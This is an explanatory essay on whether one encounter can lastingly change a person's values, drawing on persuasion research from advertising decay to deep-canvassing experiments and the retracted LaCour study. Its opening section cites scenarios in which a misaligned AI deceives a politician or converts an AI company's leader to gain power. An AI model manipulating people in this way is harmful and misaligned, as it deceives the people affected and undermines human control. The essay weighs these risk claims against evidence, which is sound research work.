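# How far one encounter can change a person's values for good, and what that implies for AI persuasion

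## What would count as a lasting change of values

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, favour or do by communicating with them. Social psychologists have studied it since their field took shape around 1920, and political scientists now run persuasion experiments with thousands of participants. A narrower question is whether one encounter can lastingly change a person's values. Some people say this happened to them during a sermon, a meeting or a talk with a stranger. An encounter is one continuous contact between a person and a persuader, lasting from a few minutes to about a day. A weekend workshop or a series of chats with the same chatbot counts as more than one encounter.

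Some accounts of the dangers of AI depend on the answer to this question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a fear of manipulation systems that can "reliably override human judgment and values". The essay *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks degrees of persuasive power up to and beyond the human maximum. Near that maximum is a persuader who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an AI seeking power needs only a few such converts, perhaps just the head of one AI company.

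Other scenarios don't require a change of values. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that convinces a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The politician keeps the same values but acts on one false belief. (Even this takes more than a single encounter, since the evidence arrives over a month, partly through staff and reports.) Google DeepMind's warning threshold doesn't mention values either. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define it by substantial changes in beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". Evidence that one conversation rarely changes values would therefore count against the story of the converted executive, but it would have little bearing on the story of the misled politician.

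### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A value is a general aim or standard by which a person judges many particular things. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and an attitude is a more or less favourable view of a particular thing. For example, a voter may believe that a party's proposed tax on large inheritances would fall mostly on ordinary families. Her dislike of the tax is an attitude, and her view of the party is a separate one. Equality is one of her values because she cares about it and uses it to judge wages, schools and court sentences as well as taxes.

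Psychologists define values in slightly different ways. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, treat a value as an attitude toward something abstract. Schwartz (2022), who developed a widely used theory of ten basic values, describes values as beliefs linked to feeling. Both treat values as general. In Schwartz's account, values apply beyond specific actions and situations, while attitudes usually concern specific ones. The European Social Survey (2023) draws the same contrast and gives social equality as an example of a value.

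Schwartz adds that people rank their values, and that the ranking guides what they do when values conflict. Few voters reject either equality or security outright, but they differ over which should give way, so a change of values will usually be a change in ranking. It should also affect many judgments. If the voter now supports the inheritance tax but judges wages and schools exactly as before, she has changed an attitude rather than a value. A change of value would mean that equality now outweighs security across all these judgments. A change of values is durable if researchers can still measure it at least three months after the encounter.

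### Why one change need not reach the next

One might expect a voter who is persuaded that a tax is fair to warm to the party that supports it and, in time, to equality. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways in which such opinions can be connected. Static constraint means that knowing one opinion helps to predict another, while dynamic constraint means that a change in one may bring about a change in another. A persuader who wants to change a value by changing someone's opinion of a tax needs dynamic constraint.

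In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) tested whether changing people's views on one issue also changes their views on related ones. They ran the same experiment on three samples of between 2,181 and 3,001 people. Participants read one of four published opinion pieces, or none, and then answered 16 questions, four on each piece's subject. In one piece, Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. The others dealt with railways, veterans' health care and bank regulation. All four blamed wasteful or meddling government, so a reader convinced by one had some reason to change their views on the other subjects too.

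The pieces changed readers' opinions on their own subjects but not on others. The direct effects were between 0.22 and 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, is roughly the typical distance of people's answers from the average), while the average effects on other subjects in the three samples were 0.004, 0.01 and −0.02 SD. According to the paper's *Errata*, which reverse the sign of the published figure, the pooled spillover was −1.7% of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. A month later the direct effects were smaller but still detectable, and opinion on the other subjects still had not moved. The effects did not spread even in the sample of congressional staffers, journalists and other professionals, whose opinions are much more closely correlated across subjects than the public's.

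Another of Coppock and Green's experiments, which repeated earlier work by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, is closer to the example of the voter and her tax. Participants saw a graph of income inequality in the United States. The researchers stretched the vertical axis for some of them, so that the rise looked dramatic. The share who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher in this group in the original study, and 23 points higher in the repeat. The group's belief that the economic system is fair was only 0.18 and 0.07 SD lower, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.18 figure comes from 336 people, so a modest real effect remains possible.

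Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They mapped which attitudes were closely related, changed one of them (on terrorism, crime or banking), and found that related attitudes moved too, usually more the closer they were. However, Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, describes dynamic constraint as an idea that researchers always cite and rarely find. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, he gave 2,414 people facts about income inequality and social mobility, and told some of them outright that the two subjects were linked. The facts had large effects on the beliefs they addressed and none on the surrounding ones. The most likely reading is that change sometimes spreads to a closely related attitude, but can't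 be counted on to spread from a policy view to a value.

This may not apply to conversations, because a person or a chatbot, unlike an article, can notice that someone is being inconsistent. Coppock and Green found that opinions can spread to other issues when someone points out an inconsistency. They took people who said they wanted smaller government but more spending on education, and pointed out the mismatch to half of them. Those people then favoured less spending on five other programmes, by 0.17 and 0.15 points in two samples, on a scale from −1 to 1.

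Influence in the opposite direction, from values to views on policy, has more support. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* treats general values as guides that people apply across issues. The possibility of changing someone's values is alarming because a persuader who succeeded could expect many of that person's attitudes to change too.

Behaviour needs to be measured separately from attitudes. Albarracin and Shavitt note that people don't always vote for a candidate they like, which is why psychologists no longer include behaviour in the definition of an attitude. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts strengthened beliefs, reversed beliefs, signed petitions and donations as four separate outcomes. The voter might sign a petition for the inheritance tax to end an awkward conversation and think no better of the tax the next day.

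### How researchers measure a change

People who agree to a long talk about inheritance tax differ from people who refuse, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the talk's effect. Researchers therefore assign people at random to have the encounter or not. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, the difference between the groups' answers then reflects the effect of the encounter plus random noise.

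This is not enough on a doorstep, because most people may never open the door. If one household in five does, and the conversation moves those who have it by 0.10 SD, the average effect across every household on the list is 0.02 SD, which is very hard to detect. A placebo conversation solves the problem. Canvassers talk to the control group about something unrelated, such as recycling, and the researchers compare the people who opened the door in each group. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends this control where it is feasible, and Broockman and colleagues showed in their own experiment that it works in door-to-door canvassing.

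Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert results into a standardised effect, written d:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / standard deviation of the outcome

If the treated group averages 55 on a 100-point scale, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then the effect size d is 0.20. Albarracin and Shavitt estimate that messages and interventions delivered at one particular time typically change attitudes by about d = 0.22, which they call small.

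Percentage points are easier to picture, but they depend on where opinion starts. If opinion is bell-shaped and evenly split on the tax, a shift of 0.20 SD raises support from 50% to about 58%. If only 10% support the tax, the same shift adds about 4 points. A rise of 8 points also doesn't mean that 8% of people changed deeply, since many of them may have been close to supporting the tax already and moved only slightly.

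The useful measure of lasting change is the retained share, which is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect measured straight after the encounter. If an effect falls from 0.20 to 0.05 SD, the retained share is 25%. Finding out how fast ordinary persuasion fades takes repeated measurements. The retained share becomes erratic when the initial effect is close to zero, because it is then one noisy number divided by another.

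Long follow-ups are also difficult because people drop out. A contributor to the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog calls this attrition a scourge that threatens to bias an otherwise clean experiment. If voters who resented the conversation ignore the later survey, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. Similar dropout rates in the treatment and control groups are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because different sorts of people may be leaving each group.

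Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, a problem known as a demand effect. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers were hoping to find. This did not alter the results, and even paying participants to give the expected answer did not reliably produce it. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design normally deals with the problem. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) offers a less comforting explanation, which is that people who skim an online survey may not notice what the researcher wants. Someone who has just spent an hour with a likeable stranger has noticed, so for face-to-face encounters it is safer to ask the questions in a separate survey with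 no visible link to the conversation.

### What an average hides

The same average change in attitude can come from a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people. Suppose a conversation shifts the average attitude to the inheritance tax by 0.10 SD. Perhaps everyone moved by 0.10 SD, which none of them would notice. Or perhaps 5% of people moved by 2 SD, enough to take someone from the middle of opinion to near one end, and the other 95% did not move at all (0.05 × 2 = 0.10). The conversation may have changed the lives of one in twenty people in the second case, but nobody's in the first. The tail is the few people who change far more than the average.

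It is hard to tell from a survey taken only after the conversation whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a long way. Assume again that opinion follows a bell curve, and that the 5% who move a long way come from all parts of the range. In the control group, 2.3% of people score more than 2 SD above the average. In the treated group, the share above that score is 2.9% if everyone moves slightly and 4.7% if a few people move a long way. Among 200 treated people, that is the difference between about six people and nine, which chance could easily produce.

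Asking the same people before and after makes it much easier to distinguish a small shift by everyone from a large change in a few. If answers given on two occasions correlate at 0.8, then after a small shift by everyone only about 0.1% of people will appear to have moved by 2 SD or more. If instead 5% of people change a lot, about 2.6% will. A placebo group is still necessary because careless answering will also produce some large apparent changes. Further surveys months later would separate people who really changed from people who ticked the wrong box, and questions on many subjects would show whether a value had moved or just one attitude. However, asking beforehand could itself influence the later answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the best-known reassuring evidence comes from six experiments with fairly practised survey-takers.

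Even good data of this kind can miss rare conversions. If one person in a thousand moves by 2 SD, the average moves by 0.002 SD, and a study of 500 people will probably not include any such person. A small average effect therefore does not rule out rare conversions, but it gives no reason to believe they happen, and it certainly does not show that a persuader could choose whom to convert.

The main kinds of evidence fall roughly into two groups. Experiments with control groups measure average changes in values well but rare, large ones badly. Life stories and news reports pick out the rare, large changes, usually without counting the people whom the same encounter left unmoved.

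| Kind of evidence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion studies with repeated surveys | How much of an effect remains after weeks or months | Narrow issues; people drop out |
| Doorstep field experiments | Real conversations with a placebo group | Only people who open the door and answer surveys count |
| One-session attempts to change values | A direct test on values | Participants may give the wanted answer; short follow-ups |
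| Accounts of sudden conversion | Descriptions of very large changes | Memory reshapes the story; the unmoved do not write one |
| Studies of cult recruitment | Who joins after a first meeting, and who stays | Recruits select themselves; many later encounters follow |
| Studies of rapid attachment | How quickly closeness forms | Closeness is not a change of values |
| Experiments with AI persuaders | Random assignment and large samples | Paid participants; mostly single beliefs or attitudes |
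| Reports of AI influence in daily life | Severe cases that experiments would miss | No control group; often many conversations |

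## How quickly ordinary persuasion fades

Most persuasion researchers ask for people's opinions a few minutes after a message and never ask again. Those who ask again days or weeks later usually find that much of the change has gone. The amount left ranges across studies from nothing after a week to about half after a month.

### Television advertising

In January 2006 Rick Perry was running for re-election as governor of Texas. Researchers working with his campaign randomly chose when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked the effect with daily telephone polls. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher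 on average in weeks when the advertisements ran. The advertisements had practically no effect on opinion the following week (−0.17 points).

Weekly averages can't show whether the effect disappeared in one day or six. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) followed it day by day. They matched interviews with about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's area. One viewing of an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence as one viewing during the previous six weeks. Half of the effect disappeared in about four days, although 5–10% survived for six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half disappeared in one or two days, and the researchers found no clear effect after about five.

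The immediate effects were also larger in lower-level races. Hill and colleagues estimate that if voters see two of one candidate's advertisements and one of the rival's in a day, the first candidate's support rises by 0.5 points in a presidential race and 2.5 points in a lower-level one.

Nobody assigned these advertisements at random, and the pollsters interviewed different people each day, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Texas. However, people who watched no television news showed no effect, as one would expect if the advertisements were responsible. The pattern also appeared in county election results from 2000, where advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times as much impact per viewing as earlier ones. Hill and colleagues write that advertisements in the lower races can win votes temporarily but not lastingly. A short-lived change of opinion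 can therefore still decide what someone does if they have to act before it fades.

### Arguments and stories

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) studied messages with more content than a 30-second advertisement. He ran 18 experiments, mostly online, in which people read or watched something, gave their opinions, and gave them again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect on opinions remained.

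Persistence varied widely around the average. Participants who read research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of the initial effect. Wording a question about gun control in terms of either public safety or individual rights had a strong effect at first and none ten days later. Coppock had expected this kind of difference, because new information gives people something to keep, while wording only draws attention to what they already know. Experiments in which he predicted strong persistence retained 58% of the initial effect, and those in which he predicted weak persistence retained 18%. This test is weaker than it appears, because he registered predictions in advance for only ten experiments, which included none of the five in the strong group. He also chose many of the experiments because earlier versions had produced large immediate effects.

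In one experiment, Coppock gave people newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as climate change and a flat tax, then surveyed them again 10 and 30 days later. The pieces retained 52% of their initial effect after 10 days and 50% after 30. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) estimated that such pieces move opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

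More recent experiments have not produced a typical figure for how much of an effect lasts. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people material from partisan news channels about breaking up large technology companies, then asked which of nine companies regulators should break up. A video from the left-leaning channel MSNBC raised the average number chosen by 0.49. A week later the effect was 0.23, or 47% of its original size. The effect of MSNBC articles went from 0.17 to 0.24 over the week, while that of articles from the conservative channel Fox News fell from 0.21 to almost nothing. The apparent growth in the MSNBC articles' effect is well within the margin of error, and fewer than four in ten of the people who read articles returned for the second survey. Baum and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found similarly mixed results. Some effects halved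 and then held for a month, while others, including the effects of information about climate change and crime, faded quickly.

The effects of stories might last longer than those of arguments, because people get absorbed in stories. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a single story with a factual message such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 SD immediately afterwards and by 0.16 SD at follow-ups an average of 62 days later.

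Stories could still lose much of their effect over time, since both figures are gaps between two messages, and a gap can stay the same while both effects shrink. For example, if a story moves people by 0.40 SD and a brochure by 0.26, the gap is 0.14. If these effects later fall to 0.20 and 0.04, the gap is 0.16, even though the story has lost half of its effect. The gap may not be steady either. Oschatz and Marker also found that it shrank by about 0.002 SD for each extra day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it would add up to about 0.12 SD, which is most of the advantage.

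| Study | Design | Immediate effect | Delay | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Random timing and volume of TV advertising in 18 Texas markets | 4.73 points | 1 week | About 0% |
| Hill and colleagues, presidential race | Interviews matched to local advertising; not randomised | 0.5 points from one day's two-to-one advantage | 6 weeks | 5–10% |
| Hill and colleagues, lower races | The same | 2.5 points from one day's two-to-one advantage | More than 5 days | About 0% |
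| Coppock, all 18 experiments | Random assignment to short messages, mostly online | Varied widely | 10 days | 44% |
| Coppock, newspaper pieces | Random assignment to one of five pieces or none | About 0.5 points on a 7-point scale | 10 and 30 days | 52% and 50% |
| Oschatz and Marker | 14 studies of a story against a factual message | Stories ahead by 0.14 SD | 1 to 180 days, average 62 | Unknown; stories still ahead by 0.16 SD |

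All the retained shares in the table come from follow-ups of less than three months, so none shows a durable change. They also concern attitudes or beliefs about particular things rather than values. Estimating the share retained at three months requires extending the curve, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape.

### One follow-up fits several curves

Suppose a message moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 points remain after 30 days. The retained share is 40%. One possibility is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion in every period:

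effect after t days = 10 × 0.4^(t/30)

If a 10-point effect shrinks to 40% of its size every 30 days, its half-life is 30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.4), or about 23 days. After 90 days, 10 × 0.4³ = 0.64 points remain.

The effect might instead have dropped to 4 points in the first week or so and then stopped falling. In that case 4 points remain after 90 days, more than six times as much. A power curve lies between these two possibilities, dropping steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The power curve that passes through 4 points at 30 days is 10 × (1 + t)^(−0.267), where t is the time in days.

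| Days since the message | Exponential decay | Power curve | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 0.64 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 365 | 0.0001 | 2.1 | 4 |

A researcher with a single follow-up at 30 days cannot tell these curves apart. Even many measurements may not be enough if they are noisy. Hill and colleagues obtained two different half-lives from the same presidential data: 2 days with a power curve, which was one of the two best-fitting curves, and 11 days with an exponential curve.

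The newspaper experiment is more informative because Coppock followed up twice. He found that 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30 days. If the effect had kept decaying exponentially at its initial rate, only 14% would have remained by then. It had almost stopped falling, at least for the time being.

Other effects may fall below half. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, researchers gave 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were initially no more persuasive than one, but a week later they had retained 83% of their effect, compared with 32% for one message. By eight weeks this difference had disappeared and only 6–8% of people remained persuaded, so anyone who stopped measuring after a week would have wrongly concluded that repetition made the change last.

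Distinguishing the curves at three months takes a large study. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey needs about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, and about 24,000 for the same chance of detecting a 0.64-point effect. A null result from an ordinary study would therefore count against the levelled-off curve, but it couldn't show that the effect had vanished.

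### The sleeper effect

Some messages may become more persuasive with time. During the Second World War, American researchers showed soldiers an army propaganda film and compared their opinions with those of soldiers who had not seen it. The difference was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the argument better than the reason for doubting it. Someone who reads a good case for a new drug and then learns that the manufacturer wrote it might dismiss the article that day, but a month later recall only that the drug is supposed to work well. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to warnings on false news stories, which may stop working once readers no longer connect the warning with the story.

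*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on how persuasion changes over time. The later measurement came an average of 18 days after the message. Among people who had reason to trust the source, agreement with the message fell by 0.21 or 0.23 SD, depending on the statistical method. Agreement rose by 0.08 SD among people who had reason to distrust the source, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so the rise can't be attributed to the message. On average, then, the small effect of messages from distrusted sources lasted but did not grow, while messages from trusted sources lost some of their effect.

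A real gain was more likely when the message was convincing in itself and the reason for distrust was strong enough to cancel its effect at first. Gains were also larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust after the message. The order matters because people who hear beforehand that a source is unreliable may not bother with its arguments.

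One experiment in the collection illustrates that a message's immediate effect must be cancelled for agreement to rise later. Participants read an argument for either a four-day working week or a ban on left turns at red lights, followed by a note disowning the message. The note wiped out the immediate effect of the four-day-week argument, and agreement with it later rose by 0.44 SD. The left-turn argument had moved people by about 0.33 SD despite the note, and agreement with it did not rise any further.

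A persuader could not rely on the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first dismiss persuades them later. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls it notoriously difficult to obtain or repeat. In Kumkale and Albarracín's collection of studies, the groups given a reason for distrust averaged only 27 people, mostly students. In Coppock's 18 experiments, no message that failed at first had a detectable effect later, though few of the experiments met the conditions for a sleeper effect. Studies lasting 18 days did not test whether a remark someone once dismissed can change their life years later, as some people say happened to them.

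### Why some changes last longer

Forgetting is the most obvious reason for decay. Kalla and Broockman, who study election campaigns, report that voters have often forgotten early attempts at persuasion by the time they vote. Reminders should help, and *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports that they do. But people can also forget an argument and keep the conclusion. Someone who expects to judge a candidate may adjust their opinion with each new piece of information and remember only the resulting opinion. Psychologists call this online processing. Someone who does not expect to judge the candidate forms an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind, and that opinion changes once the message is no longer fresh. Hill and colleagues think this second process explains why most of advertising's influence disappears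 so fast.

Competing messages can undo a change even in people with good memories. A person who reads a case for free trade on Monday may hear about a factory closing on Thursday. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell, who told participants about one new position of an invented candidate each week. Each week, participants rated the candidate mostly on the newest position. Experiments in which participants hear one side and answer straight away leave out this competition, so they probably overstate what one side can achieve in ordinary life.

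People also return to friends and relatives who still hold the old view, and agreeing with them again is often easier than arguing. There is less evidence for this explanation. Some older laboratory studies tried to make changes last by telling participants that their peers had found the message convincing. Hill and colleagues count this among several techniques that often worked, but add that the need for such heavy-handed methods shows how hard it is to produce lasting change.

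Persuasion also seems to last longer when people think carefully about the message. According to the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who weigh the arguments carefully tend to form stronger, more lasting attitudes than people who rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman on urban growth, strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared after 21 days. It lasted only among the small number who most enjoyed thinking hard. If this is right, a conversation that makes someone work through their own reasons, whether on a doorstep or with an AI, could have a more lasting effect than an advertisement.

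The strength of a person's first reaction is a poor guide to how long a change will last. Across Coppock's experiments, people did not retain a larger share of the effect when the immediate effect was larger. In the advertising data, less educated voters reacted more strongly at first than those with a middling education, but their reactions faded faster.

Differences between people may also explain why some curves level off. If four people in ten keep all of a 10-point shift and the other six lose all of it, the average settles at 4 points, just as it would if everyone kept 4 points. The people affected at follow-up may also not be the same people who were affected at first. Coppock gives the example of a message that affects half of its audience only on the first day and the other half only at the follow-up. The average effect would be the same both times, so the retained share would be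 100%, although nobody's change had lasted.

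## Doorstep conversations tested in field experiments

In December 2014, *Science* published an experiment in which a single conversation apparently had a much more lasting effect than any advertisement. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) reported on 972 voters and on canvassers who went door to door to talk about same-sex marriage, supposedly for about 20 minutes per conversation. According to the Associated Press' *Professor seeks retraction of Science article he co-authored* (2015), the article claimed that voters who met a straight canvasser returned to their old views within weeks, while those who met a gay canvasser were still more supportive nine months later. Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes* gives the claimed effect as 0.4 points on a five-point scale at first and 0.8 points after nine months, whereas the effects of most persuasion fade.

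*Science* retracted the article less than six months later. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who admired the study, had tried to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that far fewer voters agreed to take part in their pilot than the original article had led them to expect. The survey firm they believed had done the original work told them that it knew nothing of the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

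They then re-examined the data, in which voters had supposedly rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100 in several surveys. The first ratings matched those in a national survey from 2012, although the voters were meant to come from Los Angeles County. Each later rating looked like the first one plus a random number drawn from a bell curve. Real people answer such questions inconsistently and favour round numbers such as 50, but none of the thousands of respondents broke the pattern, even by ticking the wrong box or dramatically changing their mind. Broockman and colleagues showed that anyone could produce nearly identical data by adding random noise to answers from the national survey.

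Donald Green, the senior author, asked for the retraction. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) explained that the article had made false statements about its funding and about payments to participants. McNutt added that Michael LaCour had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. However, the canvassing programme he claimed to have studied was real, and its conversations might still have worked.

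### What happens in a deep canvass

The programme used deep canvassing, in which a canvasser and a voter talk for about ten minutes, on the doorstep or by telephone, and exchange personal stories without judgement. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) describes a version about immigrants living in the United States without permission.

The canvasser knocks unannounced, checks the voter's name, and asks for the voter's opinion of a policy and the reasons they see on each side. The canvasser then talks about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are an immigrant, and asks about the voter's experience with immigrants. Next, the canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion they badly needed. The voter might describe a neighbour who looked after the children during an illness. The canvasser asks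 further questions, hoping the voter will connect this memory with an immigrant's situation and say so aloud. If the voter says something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser listens and doesn't object. The canvasser waits until after this exchange to correct common misconceptions and explain why they support the policy. Finally, the canvasser asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, and why.

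Kalla and Broockman reason that people resist arguments because giving way means admitting a mistake. Someone told that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but a story is harder to argue with. The organisers spent about six weeks testing versions of the script on voters outside the study. They dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else because canvassers felt it produced less understanding. The experiments therefore tested a carefully developed conversation, though most of the canvassers were beginners.

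### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, ran the kind of experiment LaCour had claimed to have run. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and gay and transgender organisations were sending out canvassers because they feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing, and 1,825 took it. They randomly assigned about half of these voters to a conversation about transgender people and the rest to a placebo conversation about recycling. Canvassers found 501 of the 1,825 at home. They asked voters in the treatment group to recall a time when other people had judged them for being different.

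The treated group was more accepting of transgender people in all four follow-up surveys, which began between three days and three months after a single visit from a stranger. It rated them about 10 points more warmly on the 0–100 scale. By comparison, Americans' average ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Across everyone who came to the door, the average effect on an index of attitudes was 0.16 SD. Both transgender canvassers and others were effective.

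The evidence on the anti-discrimination law is weaker. The two groups supported it equally in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the third survey. The treated group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Next, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement from a campaign against a similar law. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had disappeared, and the gap was 0.30 points. Broockman and Kalla used one-sided tests for these last two gaps, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Both gaps would narrowly miss statistical significance in the usual two-sided test.

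The 501 participants were also fewer than 1% of the people invited. People who answer a university's survey and then open the door to a canvasser may be easier to talk to than most. Broockman and Kalla add that attitudes toward transgender people may have been less fixed than attitudes toward racial minorities or gay people.

### Stories compared with arguments

Kalla and Broockman's 2020 paper reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. The first took place in Tennessee and California during the 2018 election campaign, when President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, who were split into three groups. One group had the full conversation about immigrants, and another had the same conversation without the stories, which left mainly arguments and corrections. A placebo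 group spent about a minute discussing another topic, such as housing.

Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.02 SD, and its margin of error allows a real effect of about 0.05. The full conversation had an average effect of 0.08 SD across all questions and surveys. Its effect on support for policies that would help immigrants was 0.11 SD after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey, about four and a half months after the conversation. Its effect on prejudice fell from 0.07 to 0.05 SD over the same period, and the final estimate was not quite statistically significant. The evidence for lasting change is therefore stronger for policy views than for prejudice.

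The effect on policy views in the last survey was 73% of the effect in the first. This compares well with the figures for the newspaper articles and advertisements in the previous section. But the share of the initial effect that lasted may be smaller, because the first survey began four days after the conversation, too late to measure anything that faded within hours. The margins of error are also wide, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

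The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and those without stories averaged 5, so the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment, but that experiment compared conversations of 10.5 and 7.7 minutes, a smaller difference. A desire to please the researchers is a less likely explanation, because the surveys appeared unrelated to the visit and people who heard only arguments did not change their answers.

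### What 0.08 standard deviations means in people

If opinion on a policy follows a bell curve and is evenly split, a shift of 0.08 SD raises support from 50% to about 53%, or one extra supporter for every 31 people who come to the door. A randomly chosen person from the treated group would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person from the placebo group about 52% of the time. The actual answers changed by a similar amount. The share of pro-immigrant policies that people supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the share they strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

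These figures are the average effect of being assigned a conversation, among everyone who came to the door and gave their name. Some of those people said they were busy and went back inside, which lowers the average. If two in three people talk, and the conversation has no effect on those who end it straight away, an average effect of 0.08 SD across the whole group means 0.12 SD among those who talked (0.08 divided by 2/3). Kalla and Broockman give the same estimate for the immigration experiment. For the Miami experiment, the figure rises from 0.16 to 0.22 SD.

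A small average shift can include large changes in a few people, but it limits how many there can be. If nobody became more hostile to immigrants, an average of 0.12 SD means that at most 6% of those who talked moved by 2 SD or more. Such large changes could have been common only if many people moved in the opposite direction.

### Which part of the exchange matters

Kalla and Broockman's second experiment was about transgender people and took place in four American cities. Some canvassers exchanged stories with voters and showed them a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. Others only showed and discussed the video. Each version had an average effect of 0.08 SD. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone, and the effect was 0.04 SD, or 0.08 among people who had the conversation.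 In both experiments the effects lasted at least a month and persisted after an opposing advertisement, but nobody measured them at three months.

The effect of door-to-door canvassing was half as large as in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had expected a smaller effect, because the Miami organisers had long experience of this kind of canvassing and the new groups had none. Small first studies also tend to overstate effects, so the later figures are probably a better guide to what an ordinary canvass can achieve.

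In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested three parts of the exchange separately: voters recalling a similar experience of their own, talking about the experiences of someone in the group, and hearing about those experiences from someone else. Their evidence supports the last of these, which they call perspective-getting. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the video worked equally well. Hearing another person's story may be enough, even if voters don't recall experiences of their own.

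### Canvassing for candidates

Deep canvassing looks more impressive beside ordinary election campaigning. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. For contact within two months of a general election, its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Based on the existing experiments, campaigns probably persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and at most about one in 175. The new studies used placebo conversations and provided more than ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as earlier research. Nearly all found no effect on how people voted.

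Campaigns did change some minds when they contacted voters months before an election and researchers surveyed those voters immediately afterward. These effects faded, like those of advertising. Campaigns could also persuade people in primaries and in votes on single issues, where voters have no party labels to guide them. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election campaign, voters have heard most of what they care to know, and that most of them decide based on the candidate's party.

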